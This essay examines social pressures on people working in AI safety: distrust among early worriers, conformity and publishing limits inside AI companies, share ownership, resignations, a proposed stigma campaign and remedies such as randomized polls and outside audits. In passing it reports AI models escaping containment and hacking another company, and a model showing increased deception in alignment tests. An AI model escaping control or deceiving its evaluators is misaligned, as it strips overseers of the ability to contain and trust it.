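People who have made AI safety their career can't avoid the subject of extinction when they find it awkward, as a politician can. Some of them spent years failing to interest anyone in it before the public began to worry.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how he thought dismissive reactions had affected people who worried about AI "before it was cool". He had talked with about 100 of them aged 30 or over, many connected with effective altruism or the LessWrong community. He and they had seen mainstream intellectuals and institutions ignore their warnings, or scoff at them for raising the subject. At least 30 of them had concluded that such institutions know nothing and can't be trusted, and he suspected that many more had.

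Critch compared this to a trauma that one generation passes on to the next. He thought it kept older people from forming trusting relationships with newcomers and produced small groups that were hostile to the rest of the world and to each other. A young person who asked how to help might hear from a veteran that nothing could be done. Critch advised such people not to give up and to ask whether the veteran's experience would be the same today.

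Critch also argued that the distrust was a mistake, an example of the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain someone's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. For example, a driver may decide that a man who cut in front of her is selfish, when he may be rushing to hospital. Officials who ignored a warning when AI could do very little may listen now that it can do much more. Critch suggested testing this by repeating, in the same polite tone, something nobody had wanted to hear five or ten years earlier, and seeing whether someone new took an interest.

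Events since then partly support Critch. More than 100 British politicians have signed a statement about superintelligence, and in autumn 2026 the UN Security Council held a meeting on recent AI incidents. His argument counters the belief that institutions will never listen, but it has little force against the belief that they will listen too late, for example in ten years when we have only five.

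Critch's evidence about the people themselves is weak. He was reporting impressions, and he didn't say how he decided who had adopted the attitude "in a big way". He also met many of these people through a community that may attract the disaffected. Suppose there were 300 early worriers, of whom 100 stayed in that community and 200 took jobs in universities and government. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second distrusted institutions, the share would be 30% within the community but only about 13% overall. The distrust might also have come first, because people who already distrust mainstream institutions are more likely to adopt an opinion that those institutions reject.

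The claim about younger people has even less evidence. Critch didn't say how many there were, and a reader asked what effects he was seeing. Another reader knew of only one submission by effective altruists to a European consultation on AI and found it too general to be useful to officials, but didn't attribute this to trauma. Inexperience could explain it as well as distrust could. A better study would find people who raised the danger early and compare how much they trust institutions now, according to whether they got a polite hearing.

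### Silence and conformity inside the companies

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, a colleague at Anthropic wrote in a company chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report, draws on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies. It describes researchers who were already familiar with his message. Nine interviewees said that staff had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause.

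These people knew that many of their colleagues were worried, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance. They spoke freely to each other but were careful with outsiders. The report can't show how common this was, though, because employees who are worried about AI have more reason to talk to a journalist.

Employers also limit what staff can publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* (Landymore) reports that Tom Cunningham, a former economics researcher at OpenAI, accused the company in an internal message of discouraging research critical of AI's effects. Both men were critics who left, and their complaints were about what the company allowed, which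 is different from fear of ridicule. But a researcher who expects a paper to be blocked may not bother to write it.

Rules on what employees can publish vary between companies and jobs. A philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025 agreed with the company beforehand that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else, including on AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He still expected some informal pressure.

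People can also come to agree with their colleagues without anyone restricting them. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, leading a research infrastructure team, and leaving after losing confidence that the company made the world better. Zarkesh had called the culture a hive mind while still an employee, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, but hadn't noticed how far its distrust of rivals went. After three months and hundreds of conversations with outsiders, Zarkesh thought this distrust had turned important partners into enemies, and admitted to having been too prejudiced against Sam Altman.

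The size of that shift suggests that the people around Zarkesh had influenced Zarkesh's views. But the outsiders were employees of rival companies, people in AI safety and journalists, many of whom have reasons to be critical of Anthropic. The shift may have come from leaving one group's influence or from adopting another group's opinions. Zarkesh also already had doubts before leaving.

### Pay, usefulness and the decision to stay

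Safety staff at AI companies are accused of exaggerating the dangers of AI, and also of helping to build it despite sincerely fearing it. After the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Albergotti drew on long experience of corporate claims and concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that the company's leaders weren't faking their concern. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that the staff were truly concerned, but thought this made matters worse. He argued that if people who fear AI are building it anyway, everyone else will think that building it is acceptable.

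Owning shares in an AI company could affect safety researchers' judgement of whether the company should keep going, without making them less afraid of AI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Senior people usually own more shares, so if shares simply made people deny the danger, they should be less worried. But Marks also said that developers carry on because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies.

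Zarkesh describes how a company of well-meaning people could drift in that direction. If they think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and then it came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

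A small error in how an employee of an AI company judges a rival can change her conclusion about whether her job reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks the risk is 20% if the rival builds superintelligence first, and 15% if her company does. If the two are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 17.5%, compared with 20% if the rival had no competition. Her company therefore helps only if its presence adds less than 2.5 percentage points by making everyone hurry. If the true figure for the rival is 17%, that margin falls to 1 point. She could be wrong about her job because she thinks slightly too badly of the rival, even if she is honest about the danger and dislikes the race.

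Many Anthropic employees became millionaires, and some became billionaires, after the company sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that new recruits aren't there for its mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). Employees who give shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. According to an Anthropic employee, the company gives three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff donate from up to half of their shares. Someone who pledges $1 million in shares would be sending $4 million to charity, and so has an unselfish reason to want the share price to stay high.

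A reader asked the philosopher who joined Anthropic why he would accept shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. He replied that the bias was real, but that he also cared about giving money away, helping his family and being free to choose later work. He would take the shares for now, and arrange his finances so that he could afford to resign or to have the shares lose their value. Another employee said he had never noticed money affecting his advice. When a reader pointed out that people seldom notice their own biases, he accepted that outsiders needn't believe him, but thought that his friends, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more than the shares did.

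If he is right, leaving doesn't make a person unbiased, because critics of the companies have friends and prestige too.

### Those who leave and those who stay

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major releases and resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI releases a system, finds its faults and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson argued that this practice makes failures inevitable and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

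OpenAI replied that it doesn't let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was strengthening security and working more with outside evaluators. Its reply has some support. Five days before the essay appeared, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The Hugging Face breach supports Robinson, since OpenAI learned what its agents could do only after they had done it. Neither event shows how often optimism prevails inside the company, so readers have to rely partly on Robinson's word for that.

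Coxon has something to gain from being believed. He hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Landymore remarks that resignations in the industry are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or their next company. That doesn't fit every case. Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the remark, hoped to study poetry. According to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026), Coxon left about two months before he was due to receive his shares. But people who give up money can still enjoy being admired for it.

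Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked researchers at the leading companies to consider resigning. He recalled his own years of motivated reasoning and said he wasn't judging those who stayed. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejected both the argument that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally.

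Bengio has an interest here too, because he was recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just promised more than $200 million for the work. None of this counts against his argument about the companies, which readers can judge for themselves.

Those who stay mostly say they are more useful inside. Marks hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Evan Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, though he says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who joined in 2025, considered starting a non-profit or applying for a university post, but decided he could have the most effect in the near term at a company that trains large models. An Anthropic employee who makes models more capable thinks this work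 lowers the risk overall, but puts the chance that it is a horrible mistake at 25%.

Joe Benton made the opposite choice, leaving Anthropic's safety team for the testing group METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

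The first half of that dilemma depends on how many people leave. One safety researcher's resignation may change little except that the company has one fewer cautious employee, but if 200 resigned together, the company might have to delay a model. Each researcher may be waiting for others to resign first, as in Granovetter's model. Public resignations may therefore matter more because they encourage others to leave than because they stop work.

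Worried employees who stayed at Anthropic may also have helped persuade it to slow down. On 2 December 2026 Amodei announced that the company would take several steps to slow the development of its next models for safety reasons. Worried employees had been asking for a slowdown, but so had people who had left and people who had never worked there, and the announcement doesn't show whose requests mattered.

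### Stigma as a deliberate tactic

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who wanted people to call AI developers evil, had set out how this might work in a 2023 essay. At that point he took no position on whether it would be good. He expected anger about lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse to grow into a wider condemnation of the field, which would slow AI in four ways:

1. Researchers are used to admiration and have little practice at being hated, so many would move to other well-paid work such as games or cybersecurity.
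2. Investors would sell, for fear that owning shares in an AI company would make them look bad too.
3. Lawyers, landlords and suppliers of computer chips would refuse to deal with AI companies or their staff.
4. Governments would find it easier to pass bans and enforce them, because police and neighbours would already think the work was wrong.

By 2025 Miller was recommending the tactic, including against safety staff at the companies. He thought worried people held back because AI developers were their friends and housemates. He said that after a period of shame, developers should be allowed to redeem themselves by exposing what their employers were doing.

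Miller's best evidence is historical. Besides chemical weapons, he points to human cloning, which governments restricted once the public found it repugnant. But one of his critics argued that such intense stigma appears only after most people agree. Before that, onlookers who hear one person call another evil have to decide which of them is bad, and they may choose the accuser. The critic gave militant vegans as an example. Another commenter replied that most people eat meat and almost nobody builds AI, so Miller would be insulting far fewer people. That is a good answer about the public, but the critic then pointed out that campaigns against products such as tobacco had targeted companies and their leaders, and rarely ordinary researchers.

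Another objection is that stigma would disproportionately drive out employees who care about safety. A company might have 100 employees who care a great deal about safety and 900 who don't. If stigma persuaded 60 of the first group and 90 of the second to resign, the company would lose 15% of its staff, but the share who care about safety would fall from 10% to under 5%. Miller might accept this if the smaller company built AI more slowly. But the people who stayed would face less opposition from colleagues, so the company might also build AI more recklessly.

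The tactic also punishes people for an honest difference of opinion. A developer who thinks extinction is very unlikely isn't knowingly risking it, and one who thinks it likely may believe her work helps prevent it. Miller answered that these people have heard the arguments and that their own chief executives admit the danger. They should therefore have thought hard about the question, but people who think hard still disagree. Some of his critics preferred to condemn particular acts, such as breaking a promise, because an accused person can answer that kind of charge and do better next time. If worried people call each other traitors as well, anyone among them who comes to think the risk is 2% will have a reason to keep quiet about it.

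Nobody seems to have tested how AI developers respond to denunciation. If Critch is right that scoffing led worried people to dismiss mainstream institutions, then calling developers evil could lead them to dismiss their critics too. Similarly, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic can't easily lead other companies by example after alienating the people it wanted to influence.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

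One proposal is for people to write down in advance what would change their minds, as some forecasters have done in debates about AI risk. An employee could do this before joining a company, when they have no shares and few friends there. The philosopher at Anthropic said that if he couldn't write publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He was less definite about when the company should drop out of the race, saying only that such a time might come. An interviewer asked another Anthropic employee what ability in a model would make him stop. He declined to name one and said his answer would depend on the safeguards, whether the model showed signs of wanting to do harm, and whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop.

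These are sensible things to consider, but they leave the decision until financial pressure and pressure from colleagues are strongest. There is little evidence that written commitments help. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic abandoned its stated aim of not accelerating the frontier, though having stated it let people see that the company had changed course.

Anonymous polls could show how many employees want to slow down, including those who never post in the company chat. Staff may not trust a poll run by their employer, but a coin toss can protect them. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is a real opinion or the result of the coin. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the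 true figure is about 30%. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is roughly twice that of a direct question. The method would reveal opinions that people hide, but it would not correct for the ways pay or friendship has already shaped those opinions.

Some people have suggested paying safety staff only in cash, with no shares, so that a decision against releasing a model would cost them less. They could still lose their salaries, however. Safety jobs would also attract fewer good researchers if the cash didn't make up for the missing shares. An employee who owns shares may also persuade colleagues more easily, since she can tell them that a delay will cost her money too.

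Benton thinks outside reviewers are needed because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report accidents and near misses, and to let independent organisations check whether they meet minimum safety standards. METR has investigated the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders can investigate at least some failures. No one has shown whether such investigations make companies more careful.

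A reviewer with no shares in a company has less reason to give false reassurance. But reviewers may need the company's permission to see its models, and many will have friends there, as Benton does. Reviewers also depend on the good opinion of people who worry about AI, who may be quicker to praise reports of danger. A company could choose the reviewers it expects to be lenient, and its critics could quote only the harshest. Having someone else assign the reviewers and publishing every report would make both harder.
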